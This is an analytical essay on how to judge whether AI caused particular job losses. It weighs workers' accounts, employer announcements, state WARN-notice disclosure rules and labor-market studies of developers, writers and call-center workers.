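A worker can easily blame AI for a job loss that had another cause, because AI is so visible. Uchino-Beach could see the new tools every day, but most employees never see the sales forecasts that might also explain a layoff. Fortune (2025) described a software engineer who blamed AI for the loss of his six-figure job and for some 800 failed applications. A single cause could explain nearly all of those failures, so they aren't 800 separate pieces of evidence about AI. The same article reported that over 150,000 tech workers lost their jobs in 2024. He was competing with many of them, which would have made his search harder whatever had caused their layoffs.

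Workers also miss AI's effects on their own employment. Suppose a software company that usually hires eight junior programmers a year hires only three because it now uses coding assistants. It doesn't announce the change or dismiss anyone. The 200 people who apply for the three jobs see a competitive market and can't know that there would otherwise have been five more openings.

AI may also influence who is laid off. In Gallup's data, tech workers who used AI less than monthly had an 18 percent predicted probability of being out of work after a layoff, compared with 6 percent for more regular users. Employers may have kept the workers who used AI, though the two groups may also have differed in skills or type of work. A programmer who lost her job because she rarely used AI might well have heard only that the company was restructuring.

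Workers do not seem to blame AI automatically. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace research, was surprised by how few laid-off workers named it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*. "They didn't just blame AI," he said. But Gallup's respondents gained nothing by naming AI, whereas an AI Dividend applicant may get up to $12,000.

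Applicants can give a misleading account without lying. Someone in Uchino-Beach's position could quote the chief executive's script, describe the compulsory AI tools and leave out the fall in sales. She might not consider this an omission if the form asked only about AI. A program could reduce this problem by asking every applicant what else had changed at the employer, such as lost clients, falling sales or earlier rounds of layoffs. Uchino-Beach's account is more credible because she mentions the bad sales without being asked.

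### What workers know about their tasks, and what they can document

Despite these errors, workers often know things about their jobs that no dataset contains. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited publications, criticizes researchers for treating data from AI companies as sufficient and calls for more data from workers. In an interview republished in part by the AI Now Institute, a research group where he is a journalist in residence, Merchant described a "wide gulf" between tech executives' predictions and what is happening in workplaces.

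Uchino-Beach had this kind of knowledge. Her company's software supplied lesson slides, and two school districts had stopped using them. Teachers in one district knew the lessons so well that they no longer needed slides, while teachers in the other didn't care about the curriculum. The usage data would look much the same for both, but she knew the difference because she had talked to people there. She can therefore judge better than most researchers whether a system that reads usage data can do her job.

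A worker's knowledge is less helpful for predicting what an employer will do. She can be right that AI can't do the job properly and still lose the job to it. The freelancer's client, for example, agreed that AI wrote worse copy and switched to it anyway.

Records would help an assessor check an account, especially records from before the worker had any reason to think about a stipend.

| Record | What it can support | What it leaves open |
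|---|---|---|
| Message from a client or manager about AI | What reason they gave, and when | Whether the reason was true |
| Invoices from before and after the change | When orders or rates fell, and for which clients | Why they fell |
| Work logs, call counts or support tickets | Which tasks moved to an AI tool | Whether there was also less work overall |
| Instructions to train or correct a system | That the employer was trying to automate the work | Whether it succeeded |
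| The employer's later job postings | Whether it still hires people for the same work | Whether it fills jobs without advertising |

Several records together can rule out explanations that a single record can't. Suppose a copywriter bills four clients every month. One tells the copywriter in writing that it will use a chatbot from May, and its orders stop that month while the other three clients keep ordering as usual. A general slump probably didn't cause that loss. If all four had gradually cut their orders by a third, the invoices would fit a weak market as well as they fit AI.

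Freelancers can document their job loss more easily than employees because their emails and invoices are in their own accounts. Employees' messages and logs are usually on the employer's systems, and employees may lose access before they think to save anything. In the Resume Genius poll, 26 percent of laid-off workers had no warning, and 9 percent learned of the layoff from a message on a platform such as Slack or by finding they had lost access. Confidentiality rules may also forbid employees from taking documents with them. A program that required documents would therefore favor freelance copywriters over call-center agents, even if AI had displaced both. A call-center agent without documents could still give dates, name the tool and describe which calls it took over, and a former colleague could confirm these details.

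## What employers say about the cause of layoffs

Employers have information about layoffs that dismissed workers usually don't, such as the sales forecast, the budget and the alternatives that managers rejected. They also have reasons to explain a layoff differently to investors, staff and state labor departments. The best-known figures on job losses from AI are totals based on these explanations.

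### How an announcement becomes a statistic

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of job cuts announced by US employers, sorted by the reason the employer gave. Its researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive, and do not verify the reasons.

Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 of the 75,321 job cuts announced in November 2026. From January through November, they cited AI for 142,393 cuts, about 21 percent of all those announced. Challenger has linked 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, two-thirds of them in 2026.

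The monthly figures vary enormously.

| Month in 2026 | Cuts announced | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large announcements, rather than a matching improvement in AI, probably explain most of the 16-fold jump in job cuts attributed to AI between October and November. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. That month, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest total since at least 2012, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier, so the company may account for most of the sector's total. Many of the people whose jobs it plans to cut are presumably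 still at work, and some will retire or resign before 2030 rather than be laid off.

Procter & Gamble gave AI as one of several reasons, which makes its cuts hard to place in a count that sorts layoffs by reason. The categories appear to be exclusive, since Human Resources Director adds the AI cuts to the 25,107 attributed to market and economic conditions and reports the sum as 61 percent of the month's total. If so, a layoff with two causes may be counted entirely under one of them. In the earlier example of a call center that lost a client and installed a voicebot in the same month, Challenger might attribute all 50 dismissals to AI or none of them.

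The count of AI layoffs also depends on the words employers choose. In the first half of 2025, Challenger attributed 20,000 cuts to technological causes such as automation but only 75 explicitly to AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, told CFO Dive he suspected that some AI cuts were hidden under the phrase "technological update". The AI total for 2025 had reached 54,694 by the end of November. Some of this increase may be real, but employers may also have begun to cite AI for cuts they would previously have called technological.

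Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, found that companies had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and the end of October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Challenger's total through October was about 193,000, and the two figures for October alone are almost identical. The two tallies probably rest on many of the same announcements, so their similarity doesn't confirm that the employers were right about the cause.

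Goldman's tally includes only job cuts that a company announced and linked to AI. As Lichtenberg points out, it leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never post and teams that shrink as people leave. It also excludes copywriters who lose clients to chatbots, and Dean Grey's hundreds of unsuccessful applications.

Some commentators doubt the employers' explanations because AI's effect is hard to find in broader data. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor analytics firm Lightcast, said her firm was not seeing AI replace workers "en masse" in the labor data, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The employers could still be telling the truth. The US has roughly 160 million jobs, so even if AI caused all 142,393 cuts in 2026, it would have eliminated fewer than one job in a thousand.

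The fall in total announced cuts, down 41 percent from the first 11 months of 2025, is also weak evidence against them. More than half of the decline came from government cuts, which fell 92 percent after an exceptional year.

### New York's checkbox

New York was the first state to ask employers about automation when they file a WARN notice. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the change in January 2025, and that March the state's Department of Labor added a checkbox to its online form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must then select the technology from a menu that includes AI and robotics, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025).

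Every employer that files a notice has to answer the question about cause. New York's law generally covers private employers with at least 50 full-time workers in the state and requires 90 days' notice of closings and larger layoffs. It doesn't normally apply to layoffs of fewer than 25 people. In July 2026 a nurses' union said that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had replaced 12 nurses with AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). A layoff of that size would not need a notice, even if AI was clearly the cause.

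No employer appears to have ticked the box for AI. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reported that after nearly a year the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and that none gave AI as the reason. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) found that the count was still zero in May 2026 and that nobody had reported any other kind of automation either. In December, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) also reported no notices citing AI, but did not date the count.

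Nationally, employers cited AI for 4.7 percent of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Challenger. If New York employers had cited AI at the same rate in their notices, they would have done so for about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers, rather than none. The expected number for New York may be lower, since a few very large announcements elsewhere could account for much of the national share. But zero is still surprising because New York has many employers in finance, media and technology.

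One possible explanation in National Law Review is that AI did not contribute to these layoffs. Another is that employers do not know what the question means, because the state changed the form without changing the law behind it. Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory, but employers might be unsure whether it is, whether their software counts as "automation", and whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoffs or just one of several.

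An employer can also leave the box blank without lying when a client, rather than the employer, adopted the AI. Employers in New York often give the end of a contract as the reason for a layoff. Suppose a bank stops paying an outside call center because it has bought a voicebot. The call center has automated nothing and can truthfully report that it lost a contract. Its agents still lost their work to AI, at least if we compare what happened with what would have happened had the bank not had a voicebot.

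### How newer rules define an AI layoff

California has gone further than New York by writing AI into its WARN law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the change, Senate Bill 951, on September 30, 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, state law had not required employers to identify layoffs driven by AI.

Legislators changed how large a role AI had to play in a layoff for the law to cover it. One early version of the bill covered job losses caused "in whole or primarily" by AI or other automated technology, according to the law firm Ogletree. The June 22 version covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by such technology, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). That wording would have exempted nearly every employer that could point to a second reason. The final law applies to layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by technology "replacing or automating employment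 positions", but it doesn't define "substantial".

An employer covered by the new rule must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its notice. It must also give the number, occupation and location of the layoffs substantially due to automation, the type of technology, and the job functions it will take over, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish summaries. A notice like this would be much more useful to a dismissed worker than a ticked box, because she could check whether the functions listed were hers.

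The law did not change the coverage thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). To be covered, an establishment must have employed at least 75 people in the past year, and a mass layoff means at least 50 people laid off within 30 days. In the call-center example, the company would not have had to file a notice if it had only installed the voicebot and dismissed 20 agents. Because it also lost a client and dismissed 30 more people that month, it reaches 50 and may have to disclose the AI.

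It is not entirely clear when employers must start complying. Giella gives July 2027, but the enacted text does not mention that date, and California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they are enacted.

Other proposals vary in their causal wording. A January 2026 bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would amend the state's WARN law to require employers to disclose AI or automation "as a factor" in workforce reductions. The proposed automation displacement protection act, also in New York, uses the phrase "in whole or in substantial part", as California does. Unlike California, it would also count large reductions in hours and add up losses over 12 months, so an employer couldn't avoid the rule by dismissing people in small groups.

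The table shows how each wording applies to the call center, where the voicebot caused 20 of the 50 job losses. It covers only the causal test, not where the company is or whether it is large enough.

| Rule | Status | Role AI must have played | Would the call center's layoff count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York WARN form | In use since March 2025 | It "contributed" | Yes |
| New York bill of January 2026 | Proposed | "A factor" | Yes |
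| SB 951, early version | Superseded | "In whole or primarily" | No |
| SB 951, June version | Superseded | "In whole" | No |
| SB 951, final version | Enacted | "In whole or in substantial part" | Probably |
| New York automation displacement protection act | Proposed | "In whole or in substantial part" | Probably |

Since October 2026, Connecticut has also required employers to indicate in WARN notices whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change, according to Giella. "Connected to" could be looser than any of the phrases in the table.

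U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. The bill would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to Giella. It had not become law as of early December 2026.

None of the WARN rules helps someone who was never hired. New York's legislature tried to address this in June 2026 by passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (*Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, Post-Journal, 2026). Governor Hochul had not acted on it as of early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

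California's SB 951 defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as a permanent end to hiring for an occupation that AI caused "in whole or in part", a weaker causal test than the law uses for layoffs. Employers don't have to report such a cessation, but the state's Employment Development Department must report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028, and may recommend a notice requirement then.

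### Why employers overstate or understate AI's role

Companies have a reason to blame AI for layoffs when they speak to investors. A company that dismisses 500 people seems modern and efficient if it says that AI now does their work, but seems to be in trouble if it says that sales are falling. Blaming AI can also spare managers from admitting that they hired too many people a few years earlier. An AI company has a further motive, because it can present its own layoffs as proof that its product works.

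More than half of the information-technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, mentioned AI and labor together on their third-quarter results calls with investors, according to Lichtenberg. This figure doesn't show how many of them exaggerated.

Companies have different incentives when they speak to their staff, the public or a regulator. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the HR software company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg that attributing a layoff to AI carried "real reputational risk" (excerpted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). Employees might also refuse to help train a system they expect to replace them. California's new rule gives employers more paperwork if they decide that AI was a substantial cause of a layoff. Employers make that judgment themselves and hold most of the evidence that could prove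 it wrong.

Employers readily cite AI in the public announcements that Challenger counts, but none of the 162 that filed notices in New York cited it on the form. This is a strong reason to suspect that employers understate AI's role in layoffs. However, the two groups of employers are not the same, so a better test would compare what each company told its investors with what it put on its notice for the same layoff. Employers explicitly attributed only 75 cuts to AI in early 2025, compared with 20,000 to technological reasons. This also suggests that they were avoiding the term, but some of the 20,000 probably had nothing to do with AI.

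Individual cases are more persuasive evidence than the totals that employers overstate AI's role in layoffs. Sales were down and customers were unhappy when the chief executive of Uchino-Beach's former company told staff that AI was replacing roles. Even in that case, an outsider can't tell whether the cause was AI, the company's business problems, or both.

In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) makes a weaker argument, based on productivity. He doubts that automation alone explains recent layoffs, because he sees little evidence of productivity gains and because a report by the analytics company ActivTrak found that people who use AI at work put in 90 more minutes a day. But longer hours don't show that AI saves no labor. If a company cut a team from ten people to seven and gave the seven AI tools, they might well work longer hours.

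Surveys of employers provide a rough check on claims of direct replacement. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 25 percent of US establishments reported using AI in late 2026, as did over 60 percent of those in computing and publishing, according to Lichtenberg. An employer that doesn't use AI can't have given a worker's tasks to it, but could still have laid people off because it expected to use AI soon or lost customers to a rival that used it. The survey's figures on AI use don't show how many employers that use AI cut jobs because of it.

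Human Resources Director suggests a more practical test: a plan looks much like plain cost cutting if the employer can't name the work AI will change. If an insurer says its software now reads claim forms and it needs 40 fewer people to enter data, former employees could contradict that claim, which they couldn't do if it said only that it dismissed 40 people "as part of our AI transformation." California's requirement to list job functions pushes employers toward the more specific kind of statement.

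Sometimes an employer can give either reason honestly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. For example, a publisher might discover in a good year that software can do the work of six proofreaders but keep them on to avoid a fight. When advertising falls two years later, it dismisses them. They lost their jobs that year because of the downturn, but the publisher will not need to rehire them when advertising recovers, since it has the software. An outsider who hears only one of these reasons will misunderstand what happened.

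This might partly explain why the leading reason in Challenger's count changes so easily. AI was the most cited reason for three consecutive months up to May 2026, according to eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026). Market and economic conditions then led from September through November.

### Oracle and the layoffs that pay for AI

Oracle laid off a large number of workers on March 31, 2026, though estimates of how many differ widely. Former Oracle employees make up a large share of the people the AI Dividend's organizers are helping. The reason for the layoffs matters more than their number in deciding whether AI displaced these workers.

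Some former employees say the company used them to train AI systems and then fired them. If the systems took over their tasks, this is ordinary replacement, which the California rule was written to cover. The training alone doesn't prove that the systems took over those tasks.

The other possible explanation is financial. Oracle rents computing power to AI companies, which requires expensive data centers, and a company in that position may cut salaries to help pay for them. Andy Challenger made the general point in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles", according to Lichtenberg. Goldman expects companies worldwide to invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026, which is enough to affect other spending.

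Both explanations could be true of the same layoff, since a company can automate one team's work and close another team to save money. They lead to different answers under the disclosure rules. If an employer dismissed a marketing manager to free up money for servers, California's rule wouldn't cover her dismissal, because no technology replaced or automated her position. Her employer could argue that building a data center is neither "technological innovation" nor "automation" as New York's form uses those terms. Challenger would presumably count her job as an AI cut if the company mentioned AI in its announcement.

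Under the counterfactual definition, AI displaced her if the company would have kept her had it not been spending on AI. But it is hard to work out what the company would have done. It might have borrowed more, paid shareholders less or dismissed her anyway to raise profits. In a world without AI, the company would also have had no AI customers for its data centers, so it might have been smaller and might never have hired her.

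One could also reasonably object to counting her at all. If a carmaker closes a design studio to pay for a new factory, most people would say that the company moved its money, not that the factory displaced the designers. Counting every such case would make "displaced by AI" apply to almost anyone dismissed by a company with a large AI budget, including cooks and security guards.

Still, it makes sense to count the marketing manager if the company really cut her job to pay for AI, because AI's growth led to her layoff. But an aid program should record her case separately from those in which AI replaced the worker. Other companies need marketing managers, so she may need only a few months of income while she looks for a similar job. Someone whose tasks AI now performs well may find that other employers have automated them too, and may have to change occupation.

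For the former Oracle employees, an assessor would therefore need more than a general statement from the company about AI. The assessor would want to know what each person's team did, whether anyone still does that work, and whether Oracle moved it to software, other staff or another country, or stopped doing it.

### What an announcement reveals about one job

An employer's statement can be good evidence about one worker if it is specific enough. A notice that lists "answering billing questions by telephone" as a function a voicebot will take over is strong evidence that AI displaced a billing agent at that site, but it is no evidence about a payroll clerk who lost her job the same day. Procter & Gamble's plan to cut up to 30 percent of a workforce by 2030 is not specific enough to be evidence about any one worker, even though it is probably a more serious plan than many vaguer announcements.

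The employer's incentives also matter. An admission to a regulator that AI caused a layoff is more credible than a boast to investors, because it brings scrutiny and no obvious benefit. An assessor can learn almost nothing about an applicant's case from a blank box on New York's form, because employers may leave it blank whether or not AI was involved.

Even an honest and detailed notice may not show which workers lost their jobs to AI. Suppose the call center operates in California and reports that 20 of its 50 dismissals are substantially due to the voicebot. All 50 agents had the same occupation at the same site, so the notice describes Dana and Luis identically. An assessor with only the notice would have to give each of them a 40 percent chance of having lost a job to AI. To find out that only Dana lost hers to AI, the assessor would also need to know that the company dismissed its newest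 agents first, and where Dana and Luis each stood on the list.

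## What statistics show for developers, writers and call-center workers

Workers and employers can describe a particular job loss, but they can't know how many jobs there would be if nobody had adopted AI. Economists try to estimate this by comparing occupations in which AI can do much of the work with those in which it can do little. Their estimates apply to groups rather than individuals, but they matter to the AI Dividend because its organizers seem to give weight to an applicant's occupation, and because people like Dean Grey have little evidence beyond the state of their profession.

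### How researchers measure exposure

Researchers call an occupation exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, or if people already use AI for them. They measure these two kinds of exposure separately.

The usual measure of what AI could do comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US government database, and rated whether a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time each task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could save that much time alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 if it couldn't even then. An occupation's score is roughly the average of its tasks' scores.

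Suppose a call-center agent divides her time equally among five tasks. Answering billing questions and writing up calls each score 1. Changing a customer's plan scores 0.5, because an AI model would need access to the company's system. Training new colleagues in person and setting up their equipment each score 0. Her job scores 0.5 overall. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) counts scores of 0.49 and above as high exposure, so she would be near the bottom of the top group. Her score does not depend on whether her employer has bought any AI.

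These ratings are also old. Most studies use a version in which the AI model GPT-4 rated the tasks. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) points out that GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. ChatGPT came out more than a year later.

The other measure uses records of what people do with AI. For *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic matched the tasks in O*NET to conversations with Claude. They counted a task as covered if people used Claude for it often enough at work, giving full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which Claude only assists a person. Computer programmers ranked first, with 75 percent of their work covered, and customer service representatives second. In computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. The covered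 share has probably risen since the study came out in March 2026.

The two kinds of measure often disagree. Crane and Soto compared the fifth of US employment that each rates as most exposed and found that only about half of the jobs in one group were also in the other. Programmers are in both groups, so the choice of measure hardly matters for them. It may matter more for call-center workers, because the first usage data covered only individual users of the Claude chatbot and would not have included a voicebot that a phone company built for its own customers.

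### Payroll records and the youngest workers

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. The August 2026 version covers January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares how employment in each has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

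Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The same calculation a year earlier gave 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4 percent.

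Software developers and customer service representatives are both in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list both among those where early-career employment has fallen substantially. The 19 percent figure is an average that also includes young accountants, receptionists and many others, so it is not an estimate for developers alone.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It uses the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened to the exposed ones without AI, which works only if the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate. It can also exaggerate the effect on jobs. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations would each employ 100 young people without AI, but five who would have become programmers take warehouse jobs instead. The totals become 95 and 105, a gap of ten, although only five people missed out on programming.

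The study sorts people by age rather than experience, which limits what it can show about the AI Dividend's recipients. A 35-year-old former truck driver looking for his first programming job counts as mid-career, along with people who have written software for 12 years. If employers have stopped hiring beginners of all ages, the data would show it clearly only for the young. For ages 26 to 30, the study's main sample shows an estimated gap of about 5 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations, which is within the margin of error.

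Comparisons within firms are a stricter test. If a software company loses customers and shrinks, its young developers will suffer whether or not AI is involved. The researchers therefore also compared more and less exposed workers at the same firm in the same month. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues led with a within-firm result, a relative decline of 16 percent for young workers in exposed occupations. They have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, which changed the within-firm estimates more than the simple comparison. The newer within-firm estimates still point to a decline for the youngest workers, but how precise they are depends on which firms are included. The 19 percent figure therefore rules out trouble at particular firms less convincingly than the 16 percent figure seemed to.

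ADP's clients also tend to be larger than the average US employer. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. Many developers work in these industries, so the finding is more reliable for developers than for the economy as a whole.

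### Layoffs, hiring and pay

Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, apparently without dismissing more of them. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, voluntarily or not, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the others. So the payroll study is evidence of lost opportunities, one of the three harms in Merchant's description of the program, but offers little support to someone who says they lost an existing job to AI.

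Other evidence on hiring is consistent with this but weaker. Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to see how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, their rate of entry into highly exposed occupations has been about 14 percent lower than in 2022, relative to their rate of entry into unexposed ones. The result is barely statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that human resources executives mostly see AI's impact in companies merging roles and avoiding new hires.

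The best source on layoffs is California's unemployment insurance system, in which claimants pick their previous occupation from a menu. Hyman and colleagues matched these claims to exposure scores. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims from 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8 percent from 2017 to 2019, but they found no statistically significant increase. Claims through May 2026 showed no statewide surge either.

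But claims did rise after ChatGPT's release, and stayed high, among college graduates in exposed occupations. They also rose and stayed high in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. This is the most useful statistical evidence for experienced tech workers who have been looking for work since a layoff, as many of the program's first recipients have. Hyman and colleagues warn that tech companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring in this period, but find it hard to explain without AI why the pattern lasts into 2026.

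They also checked whether their method can detect layoffs due to AI. Claims from exposed workers jumped after major layoffs that were plausibly linked to AI adoption. This shows that the data pick up large layoffs of such workers, but not that AI caused them. The data also leave out people who never file a claim or who quickly find another job, as TechInformed notes. A graduate who has never had a job would normally have no earnings to base a claim on.

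Researchers have found little effect on employees' pay. In the payroll data, base salaries grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Base salary excludes bonuses, commissions and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income. An employer could also cut pay in ways that don't appear in these records, for example by replacing a salaried writer with a freelancer.

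### Evidence against a large effect

The most precise finding of no effect comes from Danish records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and customer support specialists. They linked the answers to monthly administrative records through December 2024 and compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The result was the same for early-career jobs. Employers had still changed what people did at work, for example by adding AI content generation tasks.

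This is strong evidence that chatbots had not cut pay or hours much in Denmark by the end of 2024. AI systems have since become able to finish many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so the result may not hold for 2026. But timing can't fully explain why the Danish result differs from the US payroll data, because the American gap was already large by 2024.

The method could also miss some losses. If a Danish translation agency that avoids AI loses clients to one that uses it, the workers harmed are in the comparison group. This kind of study is better at measuring whether an employer's use of AI hurt its own workers than at measuring what AI did to the market.

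US unemployment data also show little effect from AI. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in exposed occupations, and estimate that they would have detected an increase of about 1 percentage point. In July 2026, McCrory still saw no divergence in the employment data, though he noted softer hiring of young workers, according to Fortune (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among new graduates had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

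These results contradict the payroll study less than they seem to. Someone who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. The survey also often lists no occupation for young people who have never worked, so researchers can't tell whether they are looking for jobs exposed to AI. Unemployment is therefore a poor measure of lost opportunities, even though it measures hardship well. Fairlie and Wu's study is still a serious challenge to the view that AI has shut graduates out of work altogether.

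Employment growth has slowed for developers of all ages. Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve, defined "coders" as people in the occupations where programming matters most, about 3.7 percent of US workers. The number of coders grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year from then through early 2026. In the industries that employ the most coders, growth stopped.

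Some of this slowdown could have come from slower growth in the industries that employ coders. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. For example, if a fifth of an industry's staff are coders and the industry grows from 1,000 to 1,100 people, its number of coders should grow from 200 to 220. Any shortfall must be specific to coders. After this adjustment, annual growth was still about 3 percentage points lower than before ChatGPT. Headcounts don't show whether employers dismissed coders or stopped hiring them.

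A slowdown may not last, because cheaper software can create demand for more of it. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that higher productivity has brought lower prices, new products and more developers. If AI halves the work in each program and customers buy three times as many programs, employers need 50% more developers. Nobody knows whether demand will respond that strongly. Even if it does, the new jobs may go to experienced developers who can check AI's work rather than to bootcamp graduates.

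### Other explanations for the weak tech market

AI's effect is difficult to isolate because other changes happened around the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. A tax change took effect the same year, and companies were starting to regret how many people they had hired during the pandemic.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternative explanations by adjusting for other features of each occupation. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth.

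| Adjusted for | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote or hybrid work in job postings | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (could be chance) |

Accounting for interest rates makes no difference here, partly because the occupations hurt most by high rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. The test may understate the role of rates in tech because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly through industries that make goods. It may not capture what happens when a software start-up can no longer raise money cheaply. Stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

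Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Even in occupations with few graduates, young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than those in the least exposed, so education probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

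The pandemic hiring boom explains part of the decline. Early in the pandemic, employment grew much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, and that lead began to shrink in mid-2020. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the deterioration began before AI could have caused much of it. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed since the peak. About 13 of those points, lost by November 2022, only reversed the boom. If companies had only been correcting their over-hiring, the decline should have stopped around then, but it continued for another 17 points.

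Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated their analysis without technology firms, and separately without computer occupations. The results hardly changed. The researchers take this as evidence against two other explanations: over-hiring in tech, and the tax change that stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. This is good evidence that neither explains the pattern among young receptionists, for example, but an analysis that excludes developers can't show why developers lost ground. Over-hiring and the tax change both remain possible explanations for software development, the occupation that most of the AI Dividend's first recipients worked in or wanted to join.

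Crane and Soto's adjustment doesn't settle this either, because it removes only shocks that affect everyone in an industry equally, and the tax change made developers more expensive relative to their colleagues in sales. Congress restored the immediate deduction for software developed in the US in July 2025. If the tax rule had been the main problem, hiring of young developers should have begun to recover after that. The gap for young workers across exposed occupations has continued to grow.

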